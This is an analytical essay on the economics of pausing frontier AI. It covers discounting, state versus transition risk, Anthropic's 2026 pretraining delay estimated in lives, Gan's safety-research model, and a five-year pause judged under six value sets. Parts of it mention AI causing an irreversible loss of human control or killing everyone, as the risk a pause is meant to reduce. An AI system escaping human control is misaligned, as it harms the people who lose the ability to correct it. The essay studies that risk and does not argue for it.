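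Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural causes. Together, these risks total roughly 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds from the other causes. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks people could wait 1,000 years without much added risk.

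New technologies are more worrying. For this century, Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. McAleese combines these into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that delaying advanced AI would probably reduce total risk if the other dangers are shrinking or smaller than the danger from AI, and might increase it if they are growing or larger.

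Comparing the total risks makes the decision look closer than it is. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1% a year, while McAleese expects safety research to reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point a year. On his figures, people should wait the full 50 years it would take to make AI safe, which would raise their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50% to about 95%. A background risk of 1% a year would require the other dangers to be more than ten times as great as Ord thinks. The weakest part of this argument is the assumed rate of progress in safety research, which McAleese calls very uncertain.

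The danger might also arrive all at once. Suppose a new technology is due in five years with a one-off 1-in-30 chance of killing everyone, and safe AI could prevent that. Launching the AI just after the technology arrives would be worse than launching it just before, because humanity would already have taken the risk. But about two more years of safety research at McAleese's rate would offset that loss, and any wait beyond that would be a net gain. McAleese prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which reduces the other risks without taking time away from AI safety.

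### Risk per year and risk per advance

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine how the pace of technological progress in general, not just in AI, affects humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. They distinguish between state risk and transition risk. State risk accrues with every year spent in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear arsenals, while transition risk comes with each new advance. In slides from January 2025, they give building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

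If all the risk is state risk, faster progress either improves humanity's chance of long-run survival or leaves it unchanged. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% a year for another 50, and is permanently safe after that. Its chance of surviving is 82%. If all technology advances twice as fast, each period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 90%. If the future never becomes safe, disaster is certain however fast technology advances. It is also certain if people stop at today's level of technology and today's risk never falls.

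The faster path is more dangerous at first, however, because the dangerous period starts sooner. It carries a risk of about 10% over the next 50 years, compared with 5% on the slower path. If life is equally good throughout, the faster path in this example is better only for people who discount the future by less than about 3% a year, according to a new calculation.

With transition risk, the pace may not matter at all. If ten more inventions each carry a 1% risk, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take a decade or a century. Stopping before the last one would help, but slowing down would not. Jones's first model of AI risk makes this assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise it by letting the yearly risk grow with the pace of progress raised to a power ζ. The total risk from a given stretch of progress is then proportional to

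pace^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 1, the pace does not affect the total risk. When ζ is 2, as it might be if hurried experiments are harder to control, doubling the pace doubles the total risk.

The real world probably has both kinds. Suppose that at today's pace, the rest of the dangerous period would add 0.05 to cumulative risk through state risk and 0.20 through transition risk, with ζ at 2. (A cumulative risk of X means a survival chance of e^(−X).) At g times today's pace, the total is

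0.05/g + 0.20 · g

which is lowest at half the present speed. Humanity's chance of survival then rises from 78% to 82%. With the two figures swapped, the safest pace would be double today's.

In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes their explanation that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but never falls to zero while any state risk remains. The newsletter's inference that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger doesn't follow, because a positive rate can still be well below today's, as in the example above. The result also concerns changing the pace of all technologies together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in the 2024 version that supporting vaccines while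 discouraging pathogen engineering may do more for safety than any change in the overall pace.

A pause on AI is selective in this way, and its main purpose is to let safety research catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves only with the passage of time. They set the yearly risk to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology after t years and dividing by (1 + t)² represents steadily improving safeguards. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the safeguards improve too slowly to keep the total finite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

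The case for a pause therefore depends partly on whether safety researchers mainly need years to think or more capable systems to study. Bostrom expects the latter, in which case slowing AI would also slow the safety work.

AI itself carries both kinds of risk. Gan points out that systems already in use can cause a disaster in any month, whereas training a stronger one adds a risk that depends on how far capabilities advance. If development resumes along the same path afterwards, a short pause lowers total risk when

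m · A > w

where w is the monthly risk from the systems people keep running, A is all the cumulative risk still to come, and m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes. With a remaining risk of 0.20 and research that cuts it by 2% a month, a pause is worthwhile unless the existing systems carry a risk of more than 0.4% a month.

### Whether wealth makes people safer

Growth may also lower risk by making people willing to pay for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, better technology raises both consumption and danger, and a planner can give up consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies give up nothing, because they need the consumption and have less to lose. Richer ones value extra consumption less and survival more, so they eventually give up enough to bring the risk down. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets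 curve and that some have also found in pollution.

Extinction risk may not fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever. That requires γ, the curvature of utility in Jones's models, to be above 1. Otherwise people keep choosing more consumption over extra safety, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. When γ is above 1, becoming richer affects safety policy much as discounting less does. Someone who wants governments to take extinction more seriously could therefore try to make people richer instead of more patient.

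But the gain from speed is modest. If the yearly risk is 0.1% today, chosen to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and γ is 1.5, humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65%. Advancing all technology by ten years overnight would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In the example with a 20% launch risk, one year of safety research adds two percentage points. So someone who accepts this argument for growth could still support a pause on AI if it made the launch appreciably safer.

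*Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's work, reports that he considered an earlier Kuznets-curve model by Aschenbrenner the best argument that today's dangers are temporary. He objected that risk in that model came from consumption, while the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model addresses this by making technology itself a source of risk. It still assumes a planner who chooses the right amount of safety, and they acknowledge that real policy may be far from that. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

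### The paradox of doom

If the chance of extinction acts like a discount rate, then people who come to think extinction is more likely should care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox, because a greater danger would then give people less reason to invest in preventing it.

In Growiec and Prettner's model of impatience, a selfish person discounts at M + m and a family at M + m − b, where M is the yearly extinction risk, m the death rate and b the birth rate. The family's formula also holds in the long run for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. They also consider the "selfish gene", for which a child only partly replaces a parent because the child inherits about half of the parent's genes.

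With a stable population and a death rate of 0.77%, the discount rates are as follows. The gene's rate assumes that a birth offsets half a death:

| Perspective | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Selfish gene | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Family or whole population | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Raising the extinction risk adds 0.9 percentage points to the discount rate in every row, because even people who care fully about their descendants must allow for the chance that there will be none. This cuts the weight of a benefit a century away by about 60% for everyone. The discount rate rises by the largest proportion for the most altruistic people, since extinction was their only reason to discount.

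These rates depend on people's beliefs about the danger and their uncertainty about when it will strike. If everyone knew that an asteroid would end humanity in 2100, that knowledge would give them no reason to discount 2099, but they would give 2101 no weight.

The argument works well for ordinary investments. A railway that opens in 50 years has a 95% chance of finding passengers if the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, but only a 61% chance if it is 1%. It works less well for investments in preventing extinction, because those change the discount rate. With a constant yearly risk M and no other discounting, humanity can expect 1/M more years, which makes it easy to compare what three projects would add:

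| Project | Gain if M is 0.1% | Gain if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a one-off 1% risk this year | 10 years | 1 year |
| Cut the yearly risk by a tenth, permanently | 111 years | 11 years |
| Bring the yearly risk down to 0.01%, permanently | 9,000 years | 9,900 years |

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that preventing a single danger, or slightly reducing the yearly risk of extinction, is worth less in a more dangerous world. To this extent the paradox is real. But a project that ends the danger is worth more the greater the danger was. Valuing it at the old discount rate would be a mistake, because that rate no longer applies once the project succeeds.

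Growiec and Prettner allow for an exception when people believe that a measure, such as pausing dangerous AI development, will lower the risk. This exception covers almost every case in which the question comes up, because nobody adopts a safety measure they expect to fail, yet they treat it as narrow. The danger that would remain afterwards and the time the measure takes to work matter more. If bringing the annual risk down to 0.01% takes 50 years, humanity's expected survival time grows by about 8,600 years from a starting risk of 0.1%, but by only 6,000 from a starting risk of 1%, because humanity is less likely to survive those 50 years.

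The paradox may not describe real people. Growiec and Prettner offer it as one explanation for the neglect of extinction risk, but people can only discount the future because of a risk they believe in, and Growiec and Prettner also say that most governments seem to act as if the risk were zero.

### Counting the same risk twice

An analyst can put a given extinction risk into the discount rate or into the chance of survival, but not both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include pure time preference and unavoidable natural risks in their discount rate, and put human-made risks into a survival probability that policy can change. Using the Green Book's old 3.5% rate and also multiplying each year's benefits by the chance that humanity is still around would count catastrophes twice, because that rate already includes a 1% allowance mainly for catastrophes.

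In Binder's model, the error turns the correct weight e^(−xt) into e^(−2xt) and doubles the break-even rate. A worse mistake is to treat the danger of the launch itself as part of the background. Suppose an analyst hears that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years, converts this to 2.2% a year and adds it to the discount rate. The model already subtracts the 20% at launch. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best waits become:

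| Treatment of risk | Background risk of 0.1% | Background risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each risk counted once | 29 years | 8 years |
| Background risk counted twice | 23 years | 2 years |
| Launch risk also added to the discount rate | 11 months | none |

The analyst has turned the danger of AI into a reason to launch it sooner, even though waiting doesn't expose anyone to the launch risk and, in this model, is the only way to reduce that risk.

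Whether the 2.2% belongs in the discount rate depends on who is deciding. A careful company that can't stop its rivals has to treat the chance that one of them launches a lethal system as background risk, like war. If its own launch would end that danger, its best wait might be 11 months. Governments that could hold back every developer at once can choose whether to allow that risk, so it doesn't belong in their discount rate, and on these figures they should wait 29 years.

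## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI, counted in lives

People who want AI developed quickly often argue that delay will lead to deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI which would have saved people is "a form of murder". One way to estimate the deaths from a proposed pause is to multiply Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day by the pause's length. This assumes that every death is preventable and that the pause delays cures by its full length.

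### Six weeks for one company, three days for the frontier

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to run it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

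About 7.3 million people die in six weeks, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gives this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and adds that it is probably slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues, so when training starts in January, the company can use what it has learned in the meantime.

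Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long can take away much of a company's lead over its rivals even if it barely slows AI progress worldwide. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. In that case the delay would cause hardly any deaths, but it would also do little for safety.

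Amodei's other proposals would have larger effects. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how far each measure would postpone two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Median postponement | Deaths from all causes in that time |
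|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) | 350,000–520,000 |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks (AI research) | 2.4 million |
| | 4 weeks (white-collar work) | 4.9 million |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months (AI research) | 11 million |
| | 3.5–5 months (white-collar work) | 19–27 million |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the waits the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The white-collar milestone is probably the better guide for medicine, since it includes most drug discovery work.

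### From days of delay to deaths

None of the figures in the last column is the toll of a delay. If cures arrive d days later, N people die each day, and the cures would eventually prevent a share q of those deaths, the toll is

d × q × N

Each part of this is uncertain, starting with d. Delaying dangerous capabilities does not necessarily delay cures by the same amount. Medical researchers can still use existing models and those of Anthropic's competitors, so cures might not be delayed at all. But a discovery that depended on this one model could be delayed by the full six weeks.

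The share q is less than one even if AI is very good at medicine. Heart disease, cancer, lung disease and other non-communicable conditions cause about three-quarters of deaths worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. Many of the remaining deaths are from infections, accidents and complications of childbirth that medicine can already prevent or treat, but the treatment doesn't reach the people who need it. And unless AI slows ageing itself, curing one disease of old age often gives patients only a few more years before another kills them.

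In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But a new drug usually spends more than five years in human trials, and distribution can take even longer. Drugs that cure most cases of hepatitis C went on sale in 2013 and 2014, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about a fifth of people with the chronic infection had received treatment by the end of 2022.

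Distributing new cures slowly spreads the deaths caused by a delay over time without reducing their number. Suppose the cures start to reach people in ten years, take another twenty to reach everyone, and then prevent half of all deaths. A three-day delay would push that process back by three days. At today's death rate, about 260,000 more people would die, spread evenly over the twenty years. Someone who discounts at 3% a year would treat this as equivalent to 147,000 deaths today.

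The delay could cause fewer deaths if trials are the bottleneck. When new drugs have to wait for patients, laboratories or inspectors, finding one of them three days later may not change when anyone receives it. But suppose a regulator approves drugs on a fixed date each month. Finding a drug three days later usually won't change its approval date, but about one time in ten it will push approval back a month, so the average delay is still three days.

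A plausible death toll for Anthropic's delay therefore ranges from almost nothing to about 3.7 million, which is half of all deaths over six weeks. With 8.3 billion people at risk, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 32,000 would offset 260,000 deaths, and lowering it by 1 in 2,300 would offset 3.7 million. If the count also includes the 132 billion people who might be born in the next thousand years, a reduction of about 1 in 540,000 would offset 260,000 deaths.

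Nobody has measured whether six weeks of work on security and alignment achieves that much. The delay could also make things worse if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If "going badly" means that everyone dies, the difference is 1.7 billion expected deaths. A delay that raised the other developer's chance of getting there first by one in 3,200 would then add as many expected deaths as the world has in three days. For delays this short, the effect on safety and on who leads almost certainly matters more than the delay to new medicine.

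### What each side counts

Delay matters to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that.

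Amodei nevertheless wants to go more slowly. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change that chance. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. About 128 million people die every two years, so on a simple count of living people, two extra years are worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Amodei gives no weight to future people in making this case, which doesn't depend on them.

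The AI Futures Project wants much more time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Its stated goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely. The group does not say how much of the danger lies in the loss of future generations.

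The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a more general case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety work takes time, and that humanity will die if it needs more time than it has. To him, people who admit this could happen but oppose any restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, even though this delays benefits to people alive today and leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. He treats these as separate drawbacks but does not weigh either.

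Carlsmith's doubts are practical. Governments can monitor large stocks of chips much more easily than better algorithms, so any hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve during a pause. He worries most about international schemes that concentrate power and about giving an advantage to authoritarian governments, which are risks that a count of deaths doesn't measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, reject the argument from deaths without appealing to future people. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that even someone who cared only about the sick and dying should prefer other gambles, including brain preservation, to a rushed superintelligence. It adds that, as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want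 to endanger their families for a possible cure. This reply depends on the risk from AI being very high and on brain preservation having some chance of working.

Among these arguments, only Bostrom's 2026 paper states a weight for future people, and it sets that weight at zero. Leaving the weight unstated matters little for a pause of a year or two, because a modest gain in safety would save more living people than could die because of the delay, but it matters a lot for a pause of decades. The UN projects that about 1.5 billion people will die in the next twenty years. If AI would have prevented most of those deaths, someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% can't justify a twenty-year pause by counting only living people, since removing the whole risk would save just 830 million of them in expectation. If 132 billion future people are also counted, the same pause saves about 14 billion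 expected lives.

### If the pause never ends

*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes some advocates' plans for a global pause that would "hopefully" last decades while researchers work on alignment or on making people more intelligent. Some of these plans would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the LessWrong author wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone now alive would die without it. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to cheaper computing, which continues for decades, and growing investment, which depends on momentum. On this account, a pause would drive investors away and make restarting difficult.

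Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the risks, had addressed this fear three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She considers the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time low, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

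Grace's answer seems right about "never". Even on wolajacy's argument, computing would keep getting cheaper, which would eventually let people restart AI without an investment boom. But a fifty-year investment slump would outlast most people alive today, though it would be a short interruption for humanity as a whole. Grace's answer is therefore more reassuring to someone who counts future generations equally than to an 80-year-old who counts only the living.

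The chance of a permanent halt that would cancel out the benefit of a pause is easy to work out. Take a one-year pause that lowers the extinction risk from 20% to 18%, and use Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years of life after a launch and 40 without one. An immediate launch gives the average person 1,120 expected years. The pause gives 1,140, allowing for a death rate of 0.77% during the year. If the pause became permanent, the average person would get only 40. The pause stops being worthwhile once the chance of that reaches

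(1,140 − 1,120) / (1,140 − 40) ≈ 1.8%

The limit rises to about 7.6% with a discount rate of 3%, because most of the centuries that a permanent halt would take away are far off and so count for less. On the total view, without discounting, the limit is about 2.4% if humanity needs advanced AI to have a great future, and higher if it doesn't. These are new calculations, and they leave out any safety gained from a longer pause.

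A limit of around 2% is low enough to take wolajacy's fear seriously, even for someone who agrees with Grace that a permanent halt is unlikely. It also makes the design of a pause important. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses in which a company stops training stronger models, moves staff to alignment and existing products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. A company that keeps its researchers and customers can restart far more easily than one that has lost them, and a pause that ends by default is unlikely to become permanent.

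### A year of safety research in Gan's model

The value of any of these delays depends on how much safety a month of research produces, which is the main unknown in Gan's model. The model follows one leading company from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not present them as his own estimates.

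The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company puts half of it into research on stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research accumulates knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level cuts later danger by 8.3%. Moving all computing power to safety makes this knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

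Gan's main proposal is for the company to put everything into safety for a year, then begin the 18 months of development it would otherwise have started at once. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development will need only an eighth of it and the rest can keep going into safety. Every advance will arrive exactly a year later than it otherwise would have. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

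The plan also has to keep the danger below a ceiling equivalent to about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, that takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. Gan's plan meets both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

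At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure for full speed assumes the higher productivity, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. With less productive research, full speed would be even more dangerous, and the plan's advantage would be larger than the difference between these figures.

Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, so over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1%.

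### Pausing early or at the last moment

Advocates of a pause disagree about when to pause. Lifland wants a pause now. Alexander's fallback, if a global agreement fails, is for the most careful companies to keep their lead until AI systems are on the brink of superintelligence, then use it for safety research.

Gan's scenario mostly favours an early pause. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest. Pausing early produces knowledge that protects against all of the later danger, and the company runs only a fairly harmless model in the meantime. By about month 16, keeping the current model running is so dangerous that an extra month of ordinary safety research does more harm than good. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research computing moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

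Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings also lose their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. This gives some support to Alexander's plan, but the best pause still starts well before the last moment.

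### How a short horizon hides a discount rate

Under Gan's plan, customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose everything if the count stops after two years and 13% if it stops after five.

Gan discounts services at 3% a year, which would leave a service in the sixth year with about 85% of its full weight, but stopping at five years gives it no weight. For a steady stream of benefits, counting only five years gives about the same total as counting all future years at a discount rate of 20% a year. Counting only two years is equivalent to a rate of about 50%, and few people would defend rates this high if someone proposed them openly.

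The effect is stronger when benefits grow. By month 30, computing power has risen 32-fold and each unit provides service ten times as good, so the later years contain most of the value. Recalculating with Gan's formulas reproduces his 13% and gives the loss for other horizons.

Gan reports risk and service value separately and does not convert one into the other. To see how they might combine, suppose that a catastrophe ends all services for good. The last column then compares the services that customers can expect under the plan with those they can expect at full speed:

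| Years counted | Service value lost, ignoring catastrophe | Expected services, relative to full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | none |
| 3 | 62% | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 27% | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 13% | 3 times |
| 10 | 3% | 3.5 times |

Apart from the two- and five-year losses, these are new calculations. The ten-year row assumes that computing power stops growing after year five. A customer who looks three years ahead should be almost indifferent between the plan and full speed, and one who looks five years ahead should strongly prefer the plan, even if they care only about the service.

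A time horizon distorts a count of lives in the same way. If everyone died in month 18, a two-year count would record a loss of half a year of life per person, and a five-year count would record three and a half years. The average person would lose more than 38 years, and neither count would include anyone who would have been born later.

Counting whole lives makes Gan's plan look far better than the service figures do. If a catastrophe killed everyone, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would prevent about 5.6 billion expected deaths. The year's delay could cause at most about 64 million deaths. Customers also go without AI for 30 months, which would slow medical research, but even if that caused every death in the period, the total would be about 160 million.

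Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan notes that a lower starting risk scales down the risk throughout his model. If full speed carried a 5% risk, the lower of the survey medians that Jones cites, the same plan would reduce it to about 0.3% and prevent roughly 390 million expected deaths, still more than twice the 160 million. This result depends much more on the productivity of safety research than on the starting risk.

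## One five-year pause judged under six sets of values

The models so far differ in both their factual assumptions and their values, so it is hard to tell which of the two leads to a model's conclusion. This section therefore applies six sets of values to one hypothetical case. Suppose a system is ready to launch today with a 20% extinction risk. If people pause for five years, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, leaving 0.2 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8%. The figures below are new calculations unless a source is named.

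### The six calculations

The chance of surviving the launch is 0.8 today and 0.8819 after the pause. On the total view, let a successful launch today be worth 100 and leave out welfare during the pause, as the break-even rule does. Launching now is then worth 80 at any discount rate. The pause is worth

- 100 × 0.8819 × e^(−0.005) = 87.8 at a rate of 0.1%;
- 100 × 0.8819 × e^(−0.15) = 75.9 at a rate of 3%.

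For people alive today, the calculation uses Bostrom's formula. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 a year), ρ is the discount rate and k is the quality ratio. The two options are worth

Launch now: 0.8 · k/(m₁ + ρ)

Pause: (1 − e^(−5(m₀+ρ)))/(m₀ + ρ) + 0.8819 · e^(−5(m₀+ρ)) · k/(m₁ + ρ)

This gives

- no discounting, k = 1: 4.70 + 0.8819 × 0.8825 × 1,400 = 1,094 years, against 1,120 for launching now;
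- 3%, k = 1: 4.37 + 0.8819 × 0.7596 × 32.56 = 26.18 discounted years, against 26.05;
- 3%, k = 10: 4.37 + 0.8819 × 0.7596 × 325.6 = 222.5, against 260.5;
- no discounting, k = 1, actual death rate of 0.77%: 4.90 + 0.8819 × 0.9622 × 1,400 = 1,193 years, against 1,120.

The last column of the table gives the level that the pause must bring launch risk below to be worthwhile. The pause in this example brings it down to 11.8%.

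| Who counts, and how | Launch now | Pause | Better choice | Risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1% | 80.0 | 87.8 | Pause | 19.6% |
| Everyone, 3%, far more welfare after launch | 80.0 | 75.9 | Launch now | 7.1% |
| Living people, no discounting | 1,120 | 1,094 | Launch now | 9.7% |
| Living people, 3% | 26.05 | 26.18 | Pause, narrowly | 12.4% |
| Living people, 3%, life ten times as good | 260.5 | 222.5 | Launch now | Impossible |
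| Living people, no discounting, actual death rate | 1,120 | 1,193 | Pause | 17.2% |

Units differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. The quality ratio is partly a prediction about life after the launch, and the death rate in the last row is purely a matter of fact. The other differences are in values.

### Why the verdicts differ

On the total view, the pause raises the chance of survival by a tenth, from 80% to 88%. Five years of discounting at 3% takes away 14% of the value of the future, which more than cancels the gain. The two balance when

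e^(5ρ) = 0.8819/0.8, so ρ = 1.95%

An official who discounted future lives at the British government's full 3% rate would therefore launch now, but one who used only the 0.5% for pure time preference in the old Green Book formula would pause.

The verdict at 3% also depends on how much better the world becomes. Once the calculation includes the value of five years of ordinary life, launching now is better only if a year after the launch contains at least 3.4 times as much welfare as a year before it. This view adds up welfare across people, so population growth and better lives would both count towards the 3.4.

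If only living people count and nobody discounts, each person's chance of surviving both the pause and the launch matters most. With an immediate launch, that chance is 80%. With the pause, it is 77.8% (0.8825 × 0.8819) at Bostrom's death rate and 84.9% at the actual rate. A rough count of deaths gives the same result. The pause prevents 680 million expected deaths at launch, while the number of people who would die waiting is 975 million at Bostrom's constant rate but about 330 million according to UN projections.

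Statistics Times puts the actual rate at 7.67 deaths per 1,000 people for 2025. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that a crude rate like this one is not adjusted for age. It is the right figure here because the question is how many people will die during the pause, though it would be a poor way to compare the health of two countries. The pause remains better for the average person until the death rate reaches about 20 per 1,000. Even Europe, where a fifth of the population is 65 or older, has a rate of only 11.4 in INED's table. But in rich countries, most people's own annual risk of death passes 20 per 1,000 at around age 70, after which an immediate launch would be better for them if they counted only themselves.

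Discounting at 3% changes the verdict for living people from launch to pause because the five years of waiting become a much larger part of what is at stake. Those years make up 0.4% of expected life under the pause without discounting, but 17% at 3%. An immediate launch puts those years at risk as well as the later ones.

The resulting advantage is only 0.13 discounted years, or about seven weeks. It disappears if life after the launch is 3% better than life today, or if the pause makes the five years of waiting 3% worse, for instance by causing a recession, one of the side effects Bostrom lists. With the actual death rate, the advantage lasts until life after the launch is about twice as good as life today.

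If life after the launch is ten times as good, discounting favours speed instead. Waiting five years then removes 24% of the value of that life, partly through discounting and partly through deaths, whereas launching immediately puts only 20% of it at risk. Even a pause that made the launch completely safe would not be worth the wait. This result, too, relies on the high death rate. With the actual rate, waiting removes 17%, and the pause would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below 5.1%. It lowers the risk only to 11.8%, so launching immediately is still better.

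### Changing the facts

The next table keeps each set of values and changes one fact at a time. As before, a successful launch removes any background extinction risk.

| Who counts, and how | Safety progress 2% | Safety progress 30% | Starting risk 2% | Background risk 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1% | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Everyone, 3%, far more welfare after launch | Launch | Pause | Launch | Launch |
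| Living people, no discounting | Launch | Pause | Launch | Launch |
| Living people, 3% | Launch | Pause | Launch | Launch |
| Living people, 3%, life ten times as good | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Living people, no discounting, actual death rate | Launch | Pause | Launch | Pause |

At 2% progress a year, the risk is still 18.1% after five years, and the pause is worthwhile only for someone who counts everyone and hardly discounts. At 30%, the risk falls to 3.4%, and the pause is worthwhile under five of the six sets of values. It would also be worthwhile under the sixth if that calculation used the actual death rate.

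Neither rate is extreme by the standards of published models. McAleese guesses that safety research removes one percentage point a year from a 50% risk, which is 2% of the risk in the first year. The rate is much higher in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause by two rival developers. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7% if both comply for 24 months and 2.3% if they comply for 36, so the third year removes about two-thirds of the remaining risk. When the takeoff, the period of rapid AI progress, lasts 36 months instead of 18, the figures are 26.1% and 10.3%, so the third year still removes about 60%. A factual disagreement this large can easily outweigh a disagreement about future generations, and as Gan says, nobody has the measurements to settle the facts.

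If the starting risk is only 2%, a five-year pause prevents 68 million expected deaths at launch, while about 330 million people die during the pause. Someone who counts everyone and discounts at 0.1% still prefers the pause, but only by 98.3 to 98.0, and would launch immediately if the discount rate were above 0.17%.

At 10% safety progress, these are the starting risks above which a five-year pause is worthwhile:

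| Who counts, and how | Starting risk must exceed |
|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Living people, no discounting, actual death rate | 7.9% |
| Living people, 3% | 19% |
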